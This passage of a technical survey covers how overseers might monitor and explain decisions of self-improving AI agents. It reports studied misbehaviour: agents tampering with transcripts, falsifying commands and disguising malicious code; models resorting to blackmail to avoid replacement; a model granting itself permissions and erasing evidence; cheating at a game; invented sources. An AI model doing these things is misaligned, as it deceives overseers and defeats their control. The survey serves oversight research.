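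Testing whether such conversations help is also hard, because each person's questions influence the explanation they get. Kim and colleagues recommend judging the conversations by practical results, such as faster debugging. For self-improvement, one could test whether reviewers who have talked to an agent predict its next revisions better than reviewers who have only read the logs. If the conversations made reviewers more confident but no more accurate, they would have done harm.

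### Letting models do the reading

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal platform. No team of people can read that much reasoning, and using models to read it costs money. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits on some 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that rate, analysing one long transcript from each of 30,000 agents would cost about $9 million. Routine monitoring should cost much less, because METR's total also covered repeated searches of the same transcripts and other experiments.

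Volume also makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose 30 of 30,000 runs involve cheating, and a monitor catches 27 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises about 327 alarms, of which only 8% are real. Korbak and colleagues point out that frequent false alarms can be acceptable if the response takes little effort, such as having the model try the action again. If every alarm stops a revision until a person has reviewed it, the same error rate could delay the whole loop.

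The accuracy of automated readers depends heavily on what they have to find. Bürger and colleagues cite earlier work in which monitors reliably caught frontier models cheating on coding tasks, and other work in which monitors had mixed results detecting models that deliberately underperform. Technical mistakes seem harder to detect. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues had three OpenAI models, the strongest of them GPT-5.4, judge security analyses written by another model. The judges saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 analyses by a small DeepSeek model, their majority verdict matched the human label 42% of the time. Always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time.

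Of 34 incorrect analyses from three models, the judges labelled only four as incorrect. In one case, a model claimed that null characters inside a text would make a program reserve too little memory. All three judges accepted this claim, which was false because the functions that measure and copy the text both stop at the first null character. With stricter instructions, the judges accepted almost nothing. Two people who labelled the same analyses agreed moderately well (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the judges' agreement with either person was about 0.15. People could therefore reach similar judgments from the same material, which suggests that the problem was mostly with the automated judges.

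Stronger readers may benefit more from seeing a model's reasoning. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites an evaluation in which the benefit changed substantially with the strength of the reader and with whether it could see the original prompt. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a prompted model for the simpler job of scoring whether reasoning is legible and whether it covers the steps behind the answer. The scores can reveal a gradual loss of readable reasoning, but they don't account for a model that writes strategically.

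METR found that automated readers can make mistakes on long runs. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed the falsified commands. Results also depended on the instructions. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier, looser criteria that included other kinds of tampering gave about 50%.

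The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One agent submitted malicious code with a description that made it sound harmless, and the reader's summary didn't make the deception clear. When METR asked a second reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, partly because the other agents had approved it. The model used for this reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but wasn't confident it would have detected them.

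Using a different model from the agent's as the reader would reduce the risk of bias towards its own model's reasoning, though different models can miss the same problems. Developers could also measure a reader's errors by mixing in runs they know contain cheating, much as Wang and colleagues did with code changes, but the planted cheating may not resemble the kind they have never caught.

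## Attributing a decision to earlier steps

Suppose a coding agent ends a run by saving a new skill that tells later runs to test each file right after editing it. Earlier in the run, it read a request, retrieved a note from memory, ran the tests, saw three of them fail and wrote several pages of reasoning. Attribution within a run means finding out which of these steps made the agent likely to save the skill. Explaining why version 40 of the agent still has the skill would also require looking at selection between versions and the model's training.

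Much research on ag‌ent runs deals with failure attribution, the search for the step that caused a wrong result. But if the agent saves a useful skill for a bad reason, the run succeeds and there is no failure to attribute. Even in a failed run, knowing which step was the mistake doesn't explain why the agent took it.

### Revealing the history piece by piece

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, propose a method for explaining any action, whether or not the run succeeded. They split the run into components C₁, C₂ and so on, each of which is one message, thought, tool call, tool result or retrieved memory. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so it also assigns one to the whole text of an action. Qian and colleagues take the action that the agent actually chose, a, and compute its log-probability while revealing the history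 one component at a time:

ψᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

The gain of a component is the change that it brings:

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

Suppose the log-probability of saving the skill is −9.0 after the request, −8.5 after the memory note, −3.0 after the test results and −2.8 after a list of files. The gains are then 0.5 for the memory note, 5.5 for the test results and 0.2 for the list of files, so the test results are the main driver. With natural logarithms, a gain of 5.5 means the test results made the action about 245 times as likely.

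The second stage looks for the sentences that matter within a component with a high gain. It scores each sentence s by removing it and by keeping nothing else:

Drop(s) = log p(a | history up to Cᵢ) − log p(a | the same history without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | history up to Cᵢ)

The history here includes Cᵢ. Drop is high if the action depends on the sentence, and Hold is high if the sentence is enough to produce the action. The final score is their sum. If removing "three untested edits broke the build" from the test results lowers the action's log-probability from −3.0 to −7.5, the sentence's Drop is 4.5. If the log-probability is −4.0 with that sentence alone, its Hold is −1.0 and its score is 3.5. A line with the date might have a Drop of 0.1 and a Hold of −6.5, for a score of −6.4.

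### How past feedback shifts later choices

Qian and colleagues illustrate the purpose of attribution with a customer-service agent. A customer asks about a late parcel, and the agent immediately issues a refund because its memory contains high ratings for earlier refunds. The customer may be pleased, so the outcome would give no one a reason to investigate.

One of their test runs shows a similar pattern. A financial adviser told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 office chair. Earlier, the user had ignored its advice, bought an expensive laptop and reported that the laptop helped them earn $800. That report has the highest gain in the run, and within it the sentence about the $800 scores highest. A self-improving agent could make the same mistake if a revision succeeded by luck and the agent saved an enthusiastic note about it in memory.

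Past feedback can also be a good reason for a decision. In another run, a fitness-trainer agent whose instructions favour heavy lifting recommends gentle exercises because the user had reported a knee injury. The scores show what influenced the agent, but a person still has to judge whether it should have had that influence.

The method can also help check an agent's account of what it did. One agent, a research assistant, failed to find a report the user wanted, claimed to have found "alternative sources" and wrote a training manual anyway. The highest gain came from the user's request, which already described the report's main findings. This supports the suspicion that the agent made up the manual from the request.

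### What eight runs can support

The evidence is eight runs by one open model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Qian and colleagues designed seven cases themselves and took the eighth from a public benchmark. Five people independently marked the sentences they thought had most likely contributed to each action, and only sentences all five had marked counted as correct. The top-scoring sentence was correct in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for a method that only removes sentences. These figures equal 15/16 and 13/16, so the difference is probably two cases.

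This test also measures whether the scores look plausible to people. If an odd phrase that nobody would suspect swayed the model, a method that correctly identified the phrase would lose points.

The gains depend on the order in which evidence appears in the history. If the memory note and the later test results both show that untested edits broke the build, the note gets most of the gain because it comes first, even though either would have been enough. If two facts matter only in combination, the second gets most of the gain. Removing sentences has a related problem. When the history contains the same evidence twice, deleting one copy changes little, so both copies look unimportant. Hold partly corrects for this.

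Exact wording affects the scores too. A component that contains a file name can raise the probability of an action that repeats the name, even if the component had nothing to do with the choice. Qian and colleagues suggest comparing meanings instead of exact text, but leave that to future work.

The method also requires access to the probability a model assigns to a given text after any chosen history. Companies that sell access to closed models often don't provide that access, so an outsider usually couldn't apply the method to the models in the Darwin Gödel Machine or Hyperagents.

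### Running the reasoning again

Resampling needs only the ability to run the model again from a chosen point. The investigator keeps everything before a sentence, lets the model continue many times and compares the outcomes with those of continuations that keep the sentence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with 100 continuations per sentence. They counted only continuations in which the new sentence had a different meaning, since a paraphrase would reveal little about the original. The importance of a sentence S is then

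importance(S) = KL[ p(answer | a different sentence in place of S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are the same. If the agent saves the skill in 90% of continuations with the sentence and 50% without it, the sentence's importance is 0.51.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 solutions of ten difficult mathematics problems, written by an open model with 14 billion parameters. One problem was to find how many binary digits a number has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until its thirteenth sentence, where it started to convert the number to decimal. From there, far more continuations reached the right answer, 19. Making the model answer immediately after that sentence would not reveal that sentence's importance, because the model hadn't done the calculation yet. Across the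 solutions, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than the calculations.

A model may also return to an idea that the investigator has removed. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues therefore resample until the idea no longer returns. They define the idea's resilience as the number of attempts this takes. They recompute the idea's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears later.

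In one experiment, four open models faced a scenario where they could resort to blackmail to avoid being replaced. The models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", but these had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two outcomes, that is roughly a shift in probability from 50% to 53%. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail mattered more. An overseer who took the statements about survival as the reason for the blackmail would probably have been wrong. But removing a sentence doesn't remove the tendency that led the model to write it, so the experiment can't rule out that an unwritten wish for self-preservation influenced the decision.

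The result also depends on how the investigator changes the text. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, the rate of blackmail hardly changed on average. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail entirely. A handwritten edit that has little effect is therefore weak evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't matter.

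Other edits have large effects. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted a plausible but wrong reason just before a model chose between actions in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The original model followed the wrong reason in 81.75% of 400 cases. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), replacing the beginning of the reasoning or inserting a single suggested action also strongly changed which action the model preferred. The preference usually settled around the middle of the reasoning, so in the last sentence before an action, the model may only be reporting a choice it has already made.

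### From sentences to actions

Many closed models can't continue from the middle of their own reasoning. In a short research project from January 2026, Gerson and Aditya got around this by resampling whole actions, each consisting of a tool call and its result. If m is the outcome and x the prompt, the effect of action Aᵢ is

E[m | x, A₀, …, Aᵢ] − E[m | x, A₀, …, Aᵢ₋₁]

In one experiment, researchers had OpenAI's o3 play a large version of tic-tac-toe against a very strong opponent. The model could give up points for a hint or cheat by tampering with the game. For four runs, the researchers sampled 20 continuations before and after each action. They then measured how often o3 took the hint among the continuations in which it either took the hint or cheated.

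In one run where o3 cheated, the action that most increased its chance of cheating was an early attempt to read the opponent's code. The attempt failed with an error message, so it can't have taught o3 how to cheat. In a run where o3 took the hint, the share of continuations that took the hint rose from about 0.5 to 0.8 when o3 went straight to a practice game instead of trying to read the code. With 20 continuations before the step and 20 after, a difference of 0.3 is barely distinguishable from chance, but the other two runs had the same pattern. Gerson and Aditya call this moderate evidence. They don't claim to know why the failed attempt had an effect, and the effect didn't appear in GPT-5.

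### Why an irrelevant step can look decisive

Resampling an early step also makes the agent make every later choice again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that an irrelevant step can therefore seem to matter. If an agent greets the user and then picks one of two logs at random, rerunning it from the greeting will sometimes make it pick the other log and produce a different revision, so the greeting will appear to have caused the change.

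Shah chooses the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero. Deciding again after that step no longer changes the result much. When two steps cause a failure only together, he uses Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over the possible sets of other steps held fixed. In an artificial example of this kind, the two steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third received about 0. These tests used artificial models with known causes, and the demonstrations used simulated tools.

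*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows that an irrelevant step can have the same measured effect as one that influences the outcome. The paper's artificial agent first takes an irrelevant step and then retrieves a value that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After another irrelevant step, a tool call copies the value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the tool's value. In a run where both values are 1, the outcome is 1. Rerunning from either the first step or the retrieval gives an average outcome of 0.5, so both steps have an effect of −0.5, although only the retrieval of these two can influence the outcome.

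If the investigator reuses the original random numbers for the later steps, the irrelevant step's effect becomes exactly zero and the retrieval's effect stays at −0.5. But in the one run in ten where the tool reverses the value, the outcome is 0.5 whatever the agent retrieves, so the retrieval's effect is also zero. A step can also have a measured effect of zero because the agent takes the same action in every resample, which leaves no alternative to compare and no way to measure the step's influence by resampling.

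Shah's rule identified the tool call in all 60 of Mahale's simulated runs, while the largest effect with fixed random numbers identified the retrieval in 52 of them. The outcome became settled at the tool call, but the retrieval usually had the largest effect on it. An overseer who wants to block a self-improvement revision may care more about the last point at which it was avoidable, while one who wants to know where the idea came from needs the earlier step.

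### What resampling costs on long runs

The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. With 100 continuations per sentence, each about half as long as the solution on average, one solution requires

144 × 100 × 2,104 ≈ 30 million tokens.

An agent's run can be a million tokens long. Resampling it from 100 points, with 100 continuations to the end from each, would take about 5 billion tokens, plus the tool calls. If an investigator first picked five suspicious steps and ran 20 continuations from each, the total would fall to about 50 million tokens. Stopping each continuation as soon as the agent had decided whether to save the skill would reduce it further. A smaller sample is less precise, though, and the five steps may not include the one that led to the decision.

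*AGORA* (2026) uses a less compute-intensive test of whether a past step matters for the agent's next action. It samples that action from the model four times with the step in the history and four times without it, and counts how often the actions differ. The test needs little enough compute that *AGORA* repeated it for 21,523 pairs of a past step and a current situation. But it removes the step instead of resampling it, which Mahale rejects because removing the step puts the agent in a situation that it wouldn't normally meet. The test also covers only the next action, so it would miss an influence that takes several steps to appear.

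*Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one retrieved document, reruns a search agent from that point, and attributes any later change in the agent's behavior to the missing document. That is justified only if rerunning the agent with the document would have reproduced the original behavior, and Shah notes that the outputs of provider-hosted models can vary even on settings meant to remove randomness. The caution about single forks in ActiveGraph applies here too, and *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which trains software agents on pairs of continuations, gives the same warning.

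Dreadnode's *Resampling & Replay*, the documentation for a tool that reruns coding agents, distinguishes repeating a single model call from continuing the whole run. Repeating the call takes little compute but doesn't execute any tools. To continue the run, the software restores the files to their earlier state but, like ActiveGraph, can't undo outside effects. Investigators also can't edit the private reasoning of Anthropic's models in the recorded history, because the company's interface checks its cryptographic signature and rejects altered versions.

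A model that could predict the results of such experiments would make many of them unnecessary. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript from another model and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. They had already measured the effect of each change using 30 responses per prompt. None of the three tools they gave Opus for reading the other model's activations improved its predictions. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and the tools may do better on more sophisticated ones. For now, though, they don't replace rerunning the model.

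### Finding the step that caused a failure

A self-improving agent that learns from a failed run has to work out where it went wrong. The Who&When benchmark tests this with 184 failed runs. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes the runs as coming from two agent systems. Each run is labeled with the step where the earliest error that caused the failure occurred. According to Shah, the best accuracy in identifying that exact step was once only about 14%.

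*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with recent models. On short runs, which average nine steps, GPT-5.6 Terra identified the right step 52.4% of the time. On long runs, which average 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 39.3%. The percentages imply about 63 short and 28 long test runs, so these scores correspond to 33 and 11 correct answers. A self-improvement loop that relied on these diagnoses would often start from the wrong step.

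Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of seven small open models. A probe scores each step, and the highest-scoring step is its answer. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each method found the right step, using the best of three prompts for each model.

| Model | Short: prompt | Short: probe | Short: grafting | Long: prompt | Long: probe | Long: grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
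| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 10.7 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 20.6 | 44.4 | 33.3 | 17.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3 | 47.6 | 30.2 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama 1B | 20.6 | 36.5 | 34.9 | 3.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3B | 22.2 | 46.0 | 34.9 | 7.1 | 28.6 | 25.0 |
| Gemma 1B | 14.3 | 42.9 | 23.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 7.1 | 21.4 | 17.9 |

The probes did better than prompting for every model probed, on both kinds of run. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' activations contain more information about the failing step than their answers do. However, the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples while the prompted models were given none. A probe could pick up regularities in the benchmark, such as failures tending to begin early or with a certain kind of agent. Comparing the probes with a classifier given only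 each step's position and the agent's role would show how much of their advantage such regularities could explain. The probes also did worse than prompting the best large models.

Grafting, the study's intervention, tries to get the stored information into the model's answer. It works on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier text into the current position. Using labelled runs, Zheng and colleagues first find up to five "locator" heads that concentrate on the failing step when the model is about to answer. They then find up to five "writer" heads that contribute most to the step number that the model gives. On a new run, the locator heads vote for a step. The intervention then changes each writer head's internal vector z to

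z + β(‖z_last‖ / ‖v‖)v,

where v is the direction that favours the winning step's number, β sets the strength, and ‖z_last‖ is the size of the layer's combined head output at that position. This resembles steering, except that the model's own attention determines the direction anew for each run.

Grafting identified the right step more often than the best prompt for all seven models on both kinds of run, though for Qwen 7B on long runs the gain was a single run. It was less reliable at identifying which agent made the mistake, doing worse than the best prompt in three of the 14 comparisons. The results show that some heads attend to useful evidence that the model's answer doesn't fully reflect. They are weaker evidence that the model itself had identified the failing step, because people used the correct labels to choose which heads vote.

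Resampling can help test whether a labelled step caused the failure. *ToolAnchor* (2026) keeps the history before a step in a failed run, replaces the thought and action at that step, and lets the agent continue from the new result. If many of these continuations succeed and most continuations with the original action fail, that is good evidence that the step mattered. A self-improvement loop could run this check before writing a revision based on the diagnosis.

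## Reading decisions from internal activations

Resampling can show that a failed test made an agent more likely to save a skill, but researchers have to look at the model's activations to see what it computed in between. Suppose a coding agent is still reading a test log, and a probe on its activations already predicts that it will add a tool instead of editing its prompt. If such predictions are right nine times out of ten, the activations contain information about the choice before the agent acts on it. The agent has already decided only if its later action also depends on this information.

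The activations could contain this information for other reasons. For example, the log may come from a kind of task after which this agent nearly always adds a tool. Any model that processes the log competently will represent the kind of task, so a probe can predict the tool even if the model only chooses at the last moment. A probe can also make its prediction partly by combining facts that the model never combines. To check for this, researchers train the same probe on the raw input and compare the results. Steering can then test whether the model uses the information.

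### Plans in a box-pushing game

A small game-playing network has passed both checks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban from 250 million moves, without being given a simulator of the game or a planning procedure. In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, and some wrong pushes make the puzzle unsolvable.

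The network's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers. For every square, the researchers trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, or that it would never do so. Probes given the memory did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions for the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew from both ends, and the network sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as expected if the network was still working on its plan.

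To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They then steered the agent by adding the vectors that the probes had learned to its memory of particular squares. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. With edits to the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of the levels that tested its own movement, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. In a separate set of levels that tested box movement, it pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%, compared with 4.1% for random vectors. Edits to the first layer worked less well for boxes, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%. The agent clearly follows an edited plan, but the researchers repeated the "never" edits at every step, and it might not have kept to the plan otherwise.

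The researchers could guess what a Sokoban plan would consist of, and the layout of the network's memory matched the board. Neither is likely to hold for a language model choosing how to rewrite its scaffold. Its plan might be to "catch errors earlier", which has no obvious equivalent of squares and directions to train probes on.

### Looking inside a language model

Probes need labelled examples, so they can only find what someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

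h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Nearly all of the strengths a are zero for any given h. Researchers read the texts that activate a direction most strongly and give the direction a label, such as "error messages". In principle, an overseer could check the active directions during a revision for anything unexpected. But *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) points out that the dictionary reflects the text it was trained on. If that text has no examples from agents, the dictionary may have no direction for tracking a goal or committing to a multi-step plan.

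Circuit tracing aims to show how a model computes an output by following information from one component to the next. Researchers usually choose one output, often a single word, and many methods compare two nearly identical prompts. This suits questions such as why a model wrote "are" instead of "is". But a revision may involve thousands of words of code written over many steps, and the agent's input grows after each step.

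Other methods turn activations into words. The logit lens takes the step that normally converts the last layer's activations into word probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer. Earlier layers may encode information differently, so the result can be hard to read. The Jacobian lens, from a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues on "verbalizable" representations, corrects for this. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, describe how it works. For each layer ℓ, researchers estimate a matrix

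J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, position t), for t′ ≥ t

J is the average effect of a small change in layer ℓ on the final layer, at the same position or a later one. Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into words gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to write, now or later. The list can include words that never appear in the text. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations a model could put into words form a shared "workspace" inside it. The number of lists is a practical difficulty for an overseer, since a model with 48 layers would produce 48 million of them over a run of a million tokens.

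### Descriptions of activations in plain English

A natural language autoencoder produces sentences instead of single words. It consists of two language models. One receives an activation h and writes a description z, and the other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the average error

‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. A description that leaves out what is distinctive about h leads to a poor reconstruction, so the first model learns to include it.

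Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that auditors commonly use these tools before a model's release, and cite two examples from Anthropic. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself permissions it lacked and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of its activations characterised the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. An overseer of a self-improving agent would want such readings when the agent changes its own logging code.

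These descriptions may not be fully reliable, because training rewards a description for identifying an activation, which it can do while containing false statements. In an experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor model chose the true description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one, two or four false claims, it chose the true one only 56% to 64% of the time (guessing would give 50%). *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of verifiably false claims about the input doesn't fall during training.

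Separate evidence can make a particular reading more credible. A single description of a motive has no such support, but for readings about whether a model suspects a test, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) lists several checks that came out as expected. The readings differed between test and deployment transcripts, and they changed when researchers steered the model or made the prompts more realistic.

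A stronger model may also be able to learn the same thing from the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify facts such as an essay writer's native language. It did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the essay. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate still with only the essay.

Describing every token of a long run would take too much compute, so Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over windows of up to 256 tokens. At the largest window size, a run of a million tokens needs about 3,900 descriptions. Whether averaging loses a piece of information depends on how long the model represents it. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to look something up with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Descriptions revealed the invention more often as the window grew, until the window became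 longer than the invented passage. In another test, the model was hiding a secret word, which descriptions mentioned mostly at the start of its reply, and every increase in the window made the word harder to recover. If an agent decides on a revision within a few tokens, averaging could easily hide that decision.

One of their tests comes closer to measuring whether the descriptions can explain why a model did something. Qwen3-8B answered a multiple-choice question with a misleading mark next to a wrong option, and the descriptions had to reveal whether the mark had caused the error. Unlike most of the other scores, the score on this test didn't improve with a better training method or with training beyond the early stage. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. This fits Karvonen and colleagues' finding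 that reading activations didn't help predict the effects of changes to a prompt.

### Models that don't explain themselves

Reading activations takes more work than asking the model, so an overseer should learn something from it that asking doesn't reveal. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 small models with known decision rules. Each was a version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained to answer yes or no to cases described by ten fields. The cases concerned buying a car, choosing a film, or breaking a safety policy under different levels of oversight. Each model's hidden rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the fields, for example "yes if logging is off and the risk is above 70".

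A third of the models had learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third had learned to give a false rule based on other fields, and the rest had learned no explanations. GPT-5.1 received ten of a model's decisions, plus the output of one other method in most conditions, and proposed a rule. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the model's other decisions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, plus or minus about two points.

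| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

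Gradients and relevance patching were the only internal methods that reliably helped. Gradients measure how much a small change in each field's representation would shift the balance between yes and no, and relevance patching scores each field in a related way. When the explanations were true, asking the model worked best.

Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what any internal method can add. If I is the information that the method's output contains about the model's answer, beyond what the observed decisions, the explanation and the new case already provide, then

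gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2).

If the explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and even a perfect reading of the activations can't improve the prediction. If a benchmark doesn't control what the model explains, an internal method can therefore get credit for finding something that a good question would have revealed.

An analysis of the scores suggests why most of the methods failed. With the logit lens, which field was being scored explained 47% of the variation in scores, and whether the rule used that field explained only another 2%. With relevance patching, those figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly picked up what the model was reading about, not what it based its answer on.

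The gains from relevance patching are still modest. A simple program without access to the models' internals scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions by taking a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples. The program had an advantage because it was designed for rules that are trees. For rules with four fields, no method exceeded about 61% in the models without explanations. The researchers also let Claude Code, a coding agent, spend about 25 hours and $600 trying to improve the analysis. The agent found no new kind of signal, and its best version scored a point or two higher than relevance patching, mostly within the margin of error.

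Pando tests single yes-or-no decisions on inputs that people have already divided into ten named fields. A self-improving agent's reasons for adding a tool are probably harder to recover, because they may lie anywhere in thousands of lines of logs. However, training gave each of Pando's small models one narrow rule, and internal methods might extract more information from a larger model that learned its preferences through ordinary training.

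### Decisions that develop over many steps

An overseer wants to know when a long run started to go wrong. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) looked for that point in Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023 that they had trained to act in two text-based worlds. The model does simple science experiments in ScienceWorld and household tasks in ALFWorld.

The final result of a run doesn't reveal which steps were good, so the researchers first had to label the steps. They let the agent continue many times from each step and took the average final score, r. They then compared r with the scores of earlier steps that they knew to be successful or failing. For a new step, the p-value for success is

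p(success) = (number of known successful steps with a score of r or less + 1) / (number of known successful steps + 1),

and the p-value for failure uses the known failing steps with a score of r or more. Suppose r is 0.8, and 40 of 99 successful steps scored 0.8 or less, while only four of 99 failing steps scored 0.8 or more. The p-values are then 0.41 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1 for both, the step counts as a success. This method, conformal prediction, guarantees that at most 10% of truly successful steps end up labelled as failures, and the reverse, provided the new steps come from the same distribution as the old ones.

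A probe then predicted the label from the activations at the end of each step. For familiar ScienceWorld tasks, its accuracy was between 83% and 100% in the four layers reported. For unfamiliar ones it was mostly between 73% and 100%, and in ALFWorld between 60% and 95%. Kaur and colleagues conclude that the model has an internal notion of success and failure, and that a linear probe can separate the two.

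The results support a weaker conclusion. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which suggests only about 20 test examples per step, and some of the ScienceWorld figures seem to rest on about a dozen. The labelling also leaves out unclear steps, so the probe only has to classify clear ones. In ScienceWorld, its accuracy was already 100% at the second step, when the agent had hardly done anything. The probe may only have distinguished easy tasks from hard ones, which a classifier that read the task description might do as well.

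The researchers also steered the agent towards "success" at its third step, which raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. This gain could be chance, so it is weak evidence that the agent uses the direction. Three methods that require more resources, including further training, raised accuracy by between 2.8 and 6.8 points.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues followed how a decision forms within the reasoning text. Their model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each lasting 30 rounds. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The opponent always followed one of five fixed strategies, such as always cooperating, or tit-for-tat, which copies the model's previous move. The model saw only the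 last ten rounds and had to work out which strategy it was playing against.

After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers cut off the text, added a multiple-choice question about the opponent or the next move, and read the probability the model gave each answer. They call the answer about the opponent the model's belief. At the median, this belief settled 29% of the way through the reasoning against an opponent that always defected, and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat. The answer about the next move settled only after 98% of the reasoning. Changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the move better than changes in the move predicted later changes in the belief.

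That pattern is consistent with a model that identifies its opponent and then uses that information to decide how to act. But the reasoning text usually reviews the history before comparing the payoffs, so the two answers might settle in that order even if neither influenced the other. The researchers removed sentences from the text but didn't edit any activations, and they describe the internal representations as guiding the decision, not as its sole cause.

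Against tit-for-tat, reasoning made the model play worse. It gave the best move a probability of 0.71 before reasoning and only 0.35 afterwards. In 94.6% of the rounds where it misidentified its opponent, it had earlier favoured the right one but rejected it while reasoning. Some of these errors are understandable, because after ten rounds in which both players defect, tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent that always defects. A self-improving agent could similarly reject the right cause while diagnosing a failed run, then base its revision on the wrong one. An overseer who checked only the final diagnosis wouldn't see that the agent had earlier favoured the right cause.

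With the Jacobian lens, Tirapongprasert and colleagues found the word "exploit" among the top candidates 605 tokens before it appeared in the text. In 71% of rounds, words about punishment or retaliation were among the top 20 candidates at some position but never appeared in the written reasoning. Some such matches are to be expected, because the lens gives 20 candidates at every position of a long text and these words come naturally in a game of this kind. Better evidence is that their frequency depended on the opponent. They were among the candidates in 74% of reasoning segments against an opponent that moved at random, and in 59% against one that always cooperated.

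### Why a web agent clicks on things that aren't there

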